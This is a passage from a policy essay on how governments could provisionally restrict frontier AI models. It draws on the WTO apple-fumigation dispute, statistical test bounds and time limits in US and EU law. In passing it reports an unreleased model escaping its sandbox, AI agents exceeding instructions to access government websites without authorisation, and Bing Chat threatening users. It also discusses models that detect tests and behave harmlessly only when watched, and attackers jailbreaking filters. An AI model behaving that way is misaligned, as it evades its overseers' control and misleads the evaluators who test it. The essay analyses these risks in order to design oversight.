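The government intervened in a release before the agencies' 60 days were up. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but offered them only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The request reportedly arose from concerns about hacking, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI said the limited release was a short-term step and that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

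### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that it does. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them. In the Center's view, this made the next "voluntary" request hard to refuse. The Center is progressive, but the complaint also came from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

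Others objected that the order was too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it outlined a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. This is compatible with much of the Center's argument. The Center accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto.

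The June order did not make it illegal for OpenAI to sell GPT-5.6 without a licence, so the episode was not licensing in the legal sense. In practice, the government influenced who got the model and when, which is much of what a licensing authority does. But two interventions in one month do not show that every new model must pass a review. The framework might settle the question, but the administration reportedly completed it in early August without publishing it.

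Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two articles are not independent criticisms.

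An informal request can be worse for a developer than a licence. A licensing authority normally has published criteria and issues a decision that the company can appeal. A company that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge, and the June order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. An unpublished framework also makes favouritism hard for outsiders to detect. The Center imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, though it has no evidence that this has happened.

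### What state laws add

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that developers in both states must already publish test results, a safety framework and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53.

A legal duty to publish reports is a poor basis for a provisional restriction. A judge could order a developer to produce a missing report, but that does not help when the report is complete and its contents are alarming. Minnesota's law on fake nude images, by contrast, prohibits a particular function, so a court can enforce it against the product itself. A state that wants its judges to be able to block a dangerous model would have to make releasing such a model unlawful, or give an official the power to delay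 its release.

### When developers restrict themselves

Developers can act without any of these legal powers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company paused again in September after its AI agents exceeded their instructions and some accessed government websites without authorisation.

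The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. During the pause, the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

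An outside authority would have struggled to do the same. It might not have known about the incidents until OpenAI disclosed them, and would then have needed a legal basis to stop work on an unreleased model. OpenAI could act without proof or permission. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

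Outsiders have a harder time knowing whether such a pause has achieved anything. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it judged for itself whether it had met that condition. Three days before the pause ended, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. The paper describes full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence, as a goal the company is still working towards. An outside authority might have asked for more before letting training restart.

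OpenAI's motives for pausing are also difficult to check. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing a training run can free up computing power. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

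Anthropic restricted itself though no incident had prompted it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks so it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable.

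Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is hard to define or verify from outside because it is measured against Anthropic's own schedule. The 14-day wait is easier to define but almost as hard to verify, because it concerns what employees do with a model on the company's own computers. Evaluators who work inside the company could check both. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

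Even an honest and well-verified pause does not bind competitors. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a joint pause with rival laboratories, but agreement may be difficult, and a pact between competitors to hold back products could raise antitrust problems. Amodei acknowledges that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

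The binding commitments under Article 93 are a partial answer because the developer, which knows the model best, proposes the restriction, and the Commission can then enforce it. However, when the Commission accepts a commitment, it can declare that there are no further grounds for action, so a developer might offer something modest to end the matter. The new regulation partly protects against this by allowing the Commission to reopen fining proceedings it has closed if the developer breaks its commitments or the systemic risk changes significantly.

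### Amodei's outline for legislation

In June 2026 Amodei had already called for the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November essay goes further and sets out five principles for a law on frontier developers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

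1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.
3. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. It might take the form of a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors.
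5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would let officials block commercial releases and internal training or use if they "present an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants to require officials to follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

This would close the gap in Article 5(3), because the government could act on a risk without first suspecting a breach. It would also cover models that a company has not released. But "unacceptable risk" suggests that someone has already measured the risk, so legislators would have to decide whether officials can hold a model back during testing or only after it fails.

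*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors.

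The objection has some force. Risk assessments, tests and resident evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new one. An industry-wide limit on the pace of progress could also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. And if developers could choose and pay their own licensed testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient.

On the other hand, Amodei's rules would apply to frontier developers, which few start-ups can afford to become, and Anthropic would be subject to the blocking power too. The current arrangement is also open to capture. Just Security argues that the large companies may gain more from influencing a president's discretion than from a comprehensive law, since the June order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. It also warns that making the same process compulsory would entrench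 those companies further. The risk of capture depends less on whether review is compulsory than on who writes the criteria and whether outsiders can read them.

A legislature could reduce the risk of capture by dividing the work. Developers would have to report dangerous findings and could restrict their own models at once. Security agencies would contribute what they know about hacking and weapons, including classified test results. A regulator with its own testers would issue the restriction order, and could do so on specific and credible evidence of serious danger even if nobody had broken a rule. A court could overturn the order. This would be slower than direct intervention by the White House, but the regulator could act within days if the legislature let it issue a short-term order before completing an evaluation.

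Congress may take up the question in January 2027, when Democrats gain control of both chambers. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set minimum standards, so states could impose stricter rules in most areas. If Congress passes nothing, federal officials who want to hold back a model will still have to rely on requests and powers that Congress created for other purposes.

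## Deciding who must gather which evidence

After a body restricts an AI system, someone has to find out whether the restriction is justified. The codling moth dispute shows that a government can collect evidence for decades and still not learn whether it needs its own rule.

### The study that Japan never ran

Japan required exporters to test methyl bromide, a fumigant gas, for each variety of a fruit. For the first variety, they had to find a dose that killed the moth at its hardiest stage of life, then try it on 30,000 insects. If none survived, Japanese experts came to watch a further trial on 10,000. For each additional variety, exporters had to find the dose that killed half the insects and compare it with the dose for a variety that Japan had already approved. The United States said this took at least two to four years per variety.

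Variety could plausibly affect fumigation, because fruit absorbs some of the gas and a variety that absorbs more leaves less to kill the insects. Some trials had given different results for different varieties. But the three scientists who advised the WTO panel pointed out that a leaking fumigation chamber, the amount of fruit in it or the ripeness of the fruit could also explain the differences. In one Japanese study, some of the apples had been stored for one month and others for three.

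Nobody had tried to separate the effect of variety from these other causes, although the scientists thought it would be fairly easy. A laboratory could fumigate several varieties under the same conditions and measure the gas, without insects. The panel also accepted American evidence that no country had ever had to change a treatment approved for one variety to make it work on another.

Japan replied that it was already collecting information. Exporters sent data with every application, and a government research station in Yokohama was studying new varieties. The panel found that all of these studies tested whether a particular variety complied with the rule, not whether Japan needed the rule. The panel agreed that a state may learn from experience, but Japan had been testing by variety since 1969, when it first admitted a variety of Hawaiian papaya, and had still not established whether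 the rule was necessary.

### What the duty requires

The WTO Appellate Body upheld this finding. It explained that Article 5.7 doesn't specify what information a state must collect or how, and doesn't require any particular result, because the state must only "seek to obtain" more information. But the information has to help with a risk assessment, and Japan's did not, because it left open whether variety affects the treatment.

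The time allowed for review depends on how hard it is to get the missing information and on the nature of the restriction. Japan argued that it needed time to accumulate experience and that the review period should be counted from January 1995, when the sanitary agreement came into force. The Appellate Body accepted that the duty began then, but found that Japan had taken too long even though less than four years had passed, because the necessary study would have been relatively easy.

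*The Precautionary Principle in the SPS Agreement* (Amador Hasbun, 2009) divides the duty into two steps. The state must identify the gaps in the data and then make a real effort to fill them, but it need not promise any particular result. A state can therefore meet the duty with a well-designed study that gives an ambiguous answer, but not by collecting irrelevant data. According to Mondaq's *The dispute on the importation of pigs and certain pig products*, a later panel found that Russia had also failed to seek more information or to review in time its ban on pigs and pig products from the whole European Union, imposed after African swine fever appeared in four member countries.

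An AI authority could easily make Japan's mistake with software updates. Developers revise their models often, and a cautious official might require the full set of safety tests for each revision. After fifty updates the authority would have fifty reports but might never have studied whether small updates change the dangerous behaviour.

### Why a lawsuit can leave the question open

Courts rely on the two sides to bring the evidence. In England, each side normally has to disclose documents that hurt its case as well as those that help it. American lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, and a judge can let them start early when someone has asked for an injunction. The judge can also bring the trial forward and combine it with the injunction hearing. Relying on the two sides works well when the facts are already in somebody's files. If a developer has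 already tested its model's hacking ability, a court could have the results within weeks.

However, disclosure doesn't require either side to run a new experiment, and a side that expects an unwelcome result will avoid running one. In the Amsterdam case on Grok, nobody measured how often the safeguards failed. A judge can appoint an independent expert, but American judges rarely do.

The WTO's procedure has a similar weakness. One of the panel's scientists said that the American claim that one treatment would work for every variety was no more scientific than Japan's claim that it might not, and regretted that nobody had set up a research programme. As a middle course, the scientists suggested measuring how much gas each new variety absorbs. The panel ruled that this would protect Japan equally well while affecting trade less. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that ruling because the United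 States had never argued for the measure. It held that a panel can use experts to understand the evidence, but "not to make the case for a complaining party". The United States had a reason not to argue for the measure, since it wanted no tests on additional varieties.

Japan abolished its variety-by-variety tests at the end of 1999. Under the replacement rules, described in the WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (2001), exporters can either measure the gas concentration during every fumigation or fumigate a new variety under the same conditions as an approved one and compare the gas levels. The Japan Times' *Japan, U.S. settle quarantine squabble over apple imports* (2001) described the deal as a switch from testing each variety to testing each category of product, although the comparison method still involves a check on the new variety. The deal was close to the solution that the panel's scientists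 had proposed, which neither government had argued for.

### An evidence plan for a frontier model

An authority that restricts a frontier model should state in the order what it doesn't know and how it will find out. Japan told the panel that it would keep its rule until the data gave it "a sufficient level of confidence", so exporters had no definite result to aim for. The table gives a plan for the bank example.

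| Part of the plan | Bank example |
|---|---|
| Disputed question | Can the model break into the payment system of a small bank with ordinary defences, without human help? |
| Test | 300 attempts on replicas of bank networks, with the developer's filters switched off |
| Comparison | The strongest rival models, the developer's previous model and existing automated hacking tools, all with the same time and budget |
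| Access | The exact version on sale, a copy without filters, and enough computing capacity for 300 runs |
| Tester | A government institute or a laboratory with no recent contracts with any AI developer |
| Result that supports the restriction | At least 15 successes, against 5 or fewer for every alternative |
| Result that supports lifting it | No successes |
| Any other result | If the alternatives do about as well, consider the whole group. Otherwise, run 600 more attempts on new networks |

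The testers first switch off the filters to find out what the model can do. If it fails without them, nobody has to argue about how good the filters are. If it succeeds, the developer can still argue that its filters would stop criminals, so the authority needs a second test in which skilled attackers try to get past the filters.

The comparison may take more work than the main test. If one model succeeds 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, testers need about 100 attempts on each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 2 per cent and 1 per cent, they need about 2,300. An authority that can't run that many attempts should announce beforehand that it will treat small gaps as no difference.

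An authority could reasonably choose other thresholds, but it should choose them before the first run. Otherwise, the official and the developer could disagree about whether six successes are alarming or negligible, with no agreed standard to settle the dispute.

### What 300 failed attempts can show

Suppose that the model fails all 300 times. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, testers look for the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 per cent chance:

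(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If testers make 300 attempts and all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. One success in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

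The same calculation applies to Japan's moth test. If none of 30,000 insects survives, the upper bound on the survival rate is 0.01 per cent. Japan was aiming for a treatment that kills 99.9968 per cent, which leaves about 32 survivors in a million. To show that with the same confidence, exporters would have had to kill about 94,000 insects without a survivor, so Japan accepted 30,000 as an approximation.

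Whether a bound of 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often attackers can try. At that success rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and an automated attack could make that many in an afternoon.

The formula also assumes that the test attempts are independent and resemble what criminals will do. Suppose that in the second test, on filters, the testers try ten known jailbreaks thirty times each. If each jailbreak either nearly always works or never does, the 300 attempts count as only ten independent ones, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Real attackers also study each refusal, change their approach and share whatever works, so the success rate can climb after release as they invent methods that were not on the testers' list.

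A model that can detect tests causes a different problem. Suppose it detects nine tests out of ten and behaves harmlessly in those. Only about 30 of the 300 attempts then provide any information, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. Testers will seldom know the true proportion of tests detected, so they can't simply correct for it.

Testers can reduce both problems. They can give skilled attackers several weeks and let them adapt, then report the success rate and how many hours the first success took. They can also make the test look like ordinary work.

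These weaknesses matter much more when the model fails a test than when it succeeds. If one tester gets the model to break into a replica bank and another repeats the result, the model has the ability, though the replica may have been easier to enter than a real bank. No number of failures can prove that the model lacks the ability. An authority that insists on such proof will keep its restriction forever, and the WTO refused to allow that in the dispute over fire blight. The authority has to decide what bound it will accept and which kinds of attack the test must include.

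### What access testers need, and who they should be

Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation of July 2026 is a good model for access because several of its powers address these weaknesses:

- The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so a developer can't slow a test of 300 attempts to a crawl.
- Testers with the model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests. This shows what a thief or a very skilled attacker could get from it.
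- Testers can inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation. They can look for signs that it has recognised a test, and see whether it behaves differently when they suppress those signs.
- With its logs switched off, the developer can't identify the test questions and fix the model's answers to those alone.

The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a deadline, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission could compare the model with its rivals through their public services, but only with the filters on. To get the same access to the rivals' models, it would probably need a separate decision for each developer. Switching off the logs also means that if somebody steals a tester's password, the developer can't see what the thief does with an unfiltered model.

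When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, including contracts with rivals, who could gain from a bad result. It must also consider the expert's earlier work for the Commission, which is sensible because a laboratory that depends on a regulator for business may be reluctant to embarrass it. The developer can object to an expert but has to give reasons.

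### Who would rather not know

Even a good plan for gathering evidence can fail if the people who must carry it out would prefer not to know the answer. Developers also have several reasons to keep what they know to themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a design hazard in an email, an opposing lawyer could use it in court. A company that heeds this warning will have less to disclose later. The paper's example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause.

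A restriction partly reverses these incentives. A developer gains from delays in testing while its model is on sale, but loses money from them once an authority restricts the model. A developer that expects to pass the test will then want it to start as soon as possible. If a developer could end an expensive restriction by admitting testers but refuses, the authority has some reason for suspicion. The refusal is weak evidence, though, because the developer may only be worried about leaks.

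The official who imposed the restriction, by contrast, has reason to avoid testing the model. A test might show that the model was harmless and that the restriction cost a company and its customers $50 million for nothing. If the official lifts the restriction and a disaster follows, the consequences are worse. The safest course for the official's career is to keep the restriction and leave the question open. In Japan's case, the United States suspected a commercial motive, complaining that the rule kept out American varieties that competed with Japanese ones. Japan denied this. But an authority can neglect research even without a hidden motive, because it bears little of the cost of delay.

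Rivals want to find flaws and employ many of the people best able to do so, but they also profit when a competitor is restricted. They can mislead without lying, for example by reporting three successful attacks and leaving out 2,997 failures. The authority should ask for a record of every attempt and have an independent tester repeat the work. It could also ask the rival to run the same attacks on its own model and report the results.

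### What should happen if nobody runs the test

These incentives make it important to decide in advance who loses if the evidence never arrives. Under the WTO's rule, a state that neglects the research can no longer rely on Article 5.7. This puts pressure on the authority, but Lang points out that the danger can be just as real as before, and the public then loses its protection because officials were slow. In the moth dispute, the United States warned that letting such a state keep its restriction would leave Article 5.7 "drained of content", because states could keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang, who would only compel the research, replies that the article's other conditions would still limit abuse and that the remedy for neglected research is better supervision. He also notes that some countries may not be able to afford the research.

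For AI, neither rule works well alone. If the restriction ends automatically when evidence is missing, a developer with something to hide can refuse access and wait for it to end. If it continues automatically, the authority can delay testing. A better rule would make the outcome depend on who caused the delay. If the developer withholds access, the restriction should stay in place and the authority could presume that the missing result would have been unfavourable. A fine alone may not be enough, because it could cost the developer less than failing the test. If the developer has given access but the authority hasn't begun testing by the date in its plan, the restriction should end or become much milder. If both have done their part but the test is harder than expected, the authority should have to explain publicly why it needs more time.

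Courts and tribunals are used to drawing conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence. The American complaint against Japan covered eight products, but the United States submitted no evidence on apricots, pears, plums or quince. The WTO Appellate Body said the United States could have asked Japan for the reasons behind its rule under Article 5.8 of the sanitary agreement, and that if Japan had then produced no studies, this would have been a strong indication that none existed. A developer should have a similar right to ask the authority for the evidence behind a restriction, with exceptions for details that would help criminals.

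Independent testers reduce the incentive problem only if their income doesn't depend on the result. A legislature could charge all frontier developers a fee, let the authority assign the testers, and require every result to be published with dangerous details removed. For an important decision, the authority could divide the testing between two laboratories that don't see each other's results until both have finished.

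### Gathering evidence before there is a suspicion

Casper and colleagues would start collecting evidence long before anyone proposes to restrict a particular model. They wrote in response to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote an article calling for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that the article did not disclose five of the researchers' industry ties, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

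Their main reply is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a system can look safe until its first serious failure. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule about food, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose fifteen measures, including registration of frontier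 models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, reports on how people use a model after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also want courts to be able to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which none of the seven jurisdictions they examined allowed in February 2025.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. Some critics complain that the paperwork would burden developers. They reply that it is a much lighter burden than a ban and that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. Others fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

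The reply about burdens is more convincing for large companies than for small ones, so its strength depends on where a legislature sets the threshold. The answer to Casado is stronger. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but measuring it requires access to several developers' models, which developers have little reason to grant voluntarily. A government that must understand marginal risk before it can demand access may never be able to measure that risk.

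This argument supports an evidence duty better than a provisional restriction, because a provisional restriction is itself a substantive rule. An evidence duty can also have the same effect as a restriction. If a developer needs an outside assessment before it can release a model, a slow assessor delays the release just as an order would. General reports may also leave the specific question in dispute unanswered, as Japan's did for decades.

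General records are most useful for speeding up a specific test. If a developer has already registered its model, documented how to shut it down and agreed how testers would reach it, an authority can begin testing within a day of receiving a credible warning. In the bank example, restricting a harmless model costs about $1.7 million a day, so arrangements that let testers finish ten days sooner would save the developer and its customers about $17 million.

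## Setting time limits and ending the restriction

A restriction costs the developer and its customers money every day that testing continues. The order should therefore set a date on which it either ends or somebody has to decide whether to extend it. Legislators and judges have given interim measures time limits ranging from two weeks to no limit at all.

### How long interim measures last in law

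The US temporary restraining order has one of the shortest limits. Under the federal rules in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*, an order that a judge grants without notice to the other side expires after at most 14 days. The judge can extend it by the same period for good cause, but must do so before it expires and must record the reasons. A longer extension requires the restricted party's consent. In *Sample Farms v. ConocoPhillips Company* (2015), the plaintiffs filed an "emergency" request for an extension shortly before the close of business on the day before their order expired, and the judge refused it because they had not shown good cause. In 1974, the Supreme Court held that courts must treat a restraining order that outlasts the limit as a preliminary injunction, which the restricted party can appeal.

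A preliminary injunction normally lasts until judgment, with no set end date. Judgment can take years, and a plaintiff who already has the injunction may be in no hurry. A North Dakota court rule addresses this by requiring a trial within 180 days of the first interim order, unless there is good cause for delay.

Article 66 of the EU's data protection regulation limits urgent measures by national regulators to three months, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). It lets a regulator act on its own territory even though the regulator in the country where the company has its European base would usually lead the case. A regulator that wants a lasting measure can ask the Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, for an urgent binding decision.

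The cap meant that regulators in two cases had to persuade the Board within months, and only the second succeeded. In May 2021 Hamburg's regulator barred Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, but the Board declined to order final measures and told the Irish regulator to investigate instead. In August 2023 Norway's regulator temporarily stopped Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertisements. *Urgent Binding decision of the Board (Art. 66)* records that the Norwegian regulator asked for final measures and dates the Board's decision to 27 October. The decision came about a week before the Norwegian ban would have expired and led to a ban across the European Economic Area.

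The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows more time. Under Article 70, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the European Commission can order interim measures against a very large platform for a specified period and can renew them as far as this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act does not limit the number of renewals. According to *Recital 142*, part of the Act's preamble, the period can be fixed or can last until the Commission concludes its proceedings.

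In July 2026, the European Commission wrote its own interim power over AI models into Article 5(3) of the new regulation. The conditions are almost the same as those in Article 70, but there is no time limit. The power also applies only before the Commission opens proceedings, so there might be no proceedings whose close would end an order. A developer could argue in court that an open-ended order is disproportionate, but the Commission could avoid that dispute by putting an end date in every order.

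Article 5.7 of the sanitary agreement requires review within "a reasonable period of time", and tribunals decide case by case how long that is. Amador Hasbun points out that this permits long provisional measures when the missing information is hard to get, and that states may use the flexibility to disguise permanent measures as provisional ones. Some environmentalists worry instead that a provisional measure will end before a slow harm becomes visible.

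The flexible standard suits a disease that takes years to study better than it suits an AI model, which could be off the market before a tribunal decides whether the period was reasonable.

### Automatic expiry or scheduled review

An order with automatic expiry ends on its date unless someone renews it, while an order with a scheduled review continues unless someone lifts it. The choice therefore determines whether the developer remains restricted when officials are too busy, underfunded or undecided to act.

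Automatic expiry is the better default for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The authority controls the test plan and can ask for more time. If it misses the date by mistake, it can issue a new order within a day, and the harm during that day is usually limited.

This reasoning fails when the order delays the publication of a model's weights. The developer could publish them as soon as the order expires, and a new order the next morning would be useless. For such cases, a legislature could still let the order expire but require the developer to give two weeks' notice before publishing, so that the authority has time to act on late evidence.

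A time limit also needs a rule about who carries the burden of proof at renewal. In an American court, the party that wants an extension has to show good cause, usually by showing that the original reasons still apply. But under Article 5.7, according to Amador Hasbun, an exporting country has to make an initial case that the restricting state has broken the article before that state has to defend its measure. A state can therefore miss its review without having to explain itself until another government brings a complaint, which may never happen.

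For AI, the authority should bear the burden of proof, because it chose the tests and can explain why they are late. That burden should increase with each renewal. A credible report from one laboratory may justify the first order, but the same report should not be enough to renew it a month later. By then the authority should be able to produce test results or explain what prevented it from getting them.

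### Calculating the first period from the tests

An authority can derive the length of the first order from its evidence plan. In the bank example, the plan calls for 300 attempts to break into replica banks. Suppose the testers compare the suspected model with two rival models, the developer's previous model and one existing hacking tool. That makes five systems and 1,500 attempts. If each attempt takes eight hours and the testers can run 50 at once, the time needed is

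1,500 × 8 / 50 = 240 hours, or 10 days

The testers also need three days to set up access and four days to check the results and repeat any surprising ones. The developer's reply and the authority's decision take another three days. The total is 20 days, and a five-day margin for breakdowns brings the first order to 25 days.

The same method gives the length of a renewal. If the result is unclear, the testers will make 600 more attempts with the suspected model, as planned, which will take 600 × 8 / 50 = 96 hours, or four days. They already have access, so the renewal needs only those four days plus seven for checking, reply and decision, and should last 11 days. An authority that asks for another 25 days would have to justify the extra 14.

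The calculation also shows that renting more computers would shorten the restriction. With enough computers to run 100 attempts at once, the main test takes five days instead of 10. Restricting a harmless model costs about $1.7 million a day in this example, so the extra computers save about $8 million and are probably worth renting.

Some tests have no predictable length; nobody can say in advance, for example, how long skilled attackers will need to defeat a new filter. The authority can still set a time limit for their attempts, such as three weeks, and decide beforehand what it will conclude if they fail. Harms that take years to appear, such as the effects of AI companions on loneliness, can't be measured during a short restriction. A legislature that wants to limit such a system should debate an ordinary rule with a review date.

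### Repeating the comparison at each renewal

A model's marginal harm depends on what other models can do, and that changes quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months they therefore grow by a factor of

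2^(t/3.6)

Horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days, about 1.8-fold in 90 days and about threefold in 180 days. In January, METR (2026) described the older trend as a doubling around every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, horizons would grow only 1.3-fold in 90 days, so an authority that planned its renewals on the older figure would now be checking too rarely.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would put 90-day growth between about 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also warns that METR may have used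 more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. The public data are not enough to settle this. Because an error in the human times would affect all models tested on the same tasks, an authority should compare models on those tasks instead of restricting every model above a fixed number of hours.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of when rivals will catch up. If a restricted model's horizon is L times that of the best available rival, and rivals improve at the general rate, they will match it after 3.6 × log₂(L) months. A model with a horizon 50 per cent longer than the rival's keeps its lead for about 64 days, and one with twice the rival's horizon keeps it for about 110 days.

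In the bank example, restricting the system was the wrong decision if rivals could supply 90 per cent of the dangerous ability. If rivals reach that level only after 90 days, and the testers' estimate of the danger has not changed, the first order was right but renewing it on day 90 would be wrong. The authority has to test the rivals again to learn that they have caught up, because a comparison from the first week would still show the restricted system far ahead.

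Time horizons are only a reason to repeat the comparison. They are weak evidence of a model's abilities in biology, and a model could double its horizon on programming tasks without becoming better at hacking banks. If the new comparison shows that several models are now equally dangerous, the authority should consider the whole group before it lifts the restriction on the first one.

### Four possible endings

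The authority can lift the restriction completely. In the bank example, it would do this if the model failed all 300 times, or if everyone could already get the same help elsewhere and restricting the whole group was not worthwhile.

The authority can ease the restriction subject to release conditions. Suppose the model does break into the replica banks, but the developer has built a filter for such requests. The authority could give vetted banks access at once, and everyone else access after skilled attackers have tried for three weeks to defeat the filter and failed. A good release condition addresses the danger that prompted the order, is something the developer can achieve, and specifies the test. A condition requiring "adequate safeguards" specifies no test, so a developer cannot know when it has met the condition and an official can always ask for more.

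Renewing a restriction is appropriate when a particular test is unfinished and its result could still change the decision. Without such a test, more time will not help.

The last possibility is a permanent rule. If testers confirm that the model is dangerous and nobody can make it safe, the evidence is no longer incomplete, and the authority should use the legal procedure for permanent bans. Because that procedure may take months, a legislature could let the provisional restriction continue in the meantime, but only after the authority has formally proposed the permanent rule and only until a fixed date. Otherwise the authority could keep the restriction in place for years by promising a permanent rule.

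### How governments ended restrictions on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Italy, South Korea, Malaysia and Indonesia have each restricted a well-known AI service and then let it return. The Philippines also blocked Grok briefly.

| Restriction | Dates | Length | Main basis for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
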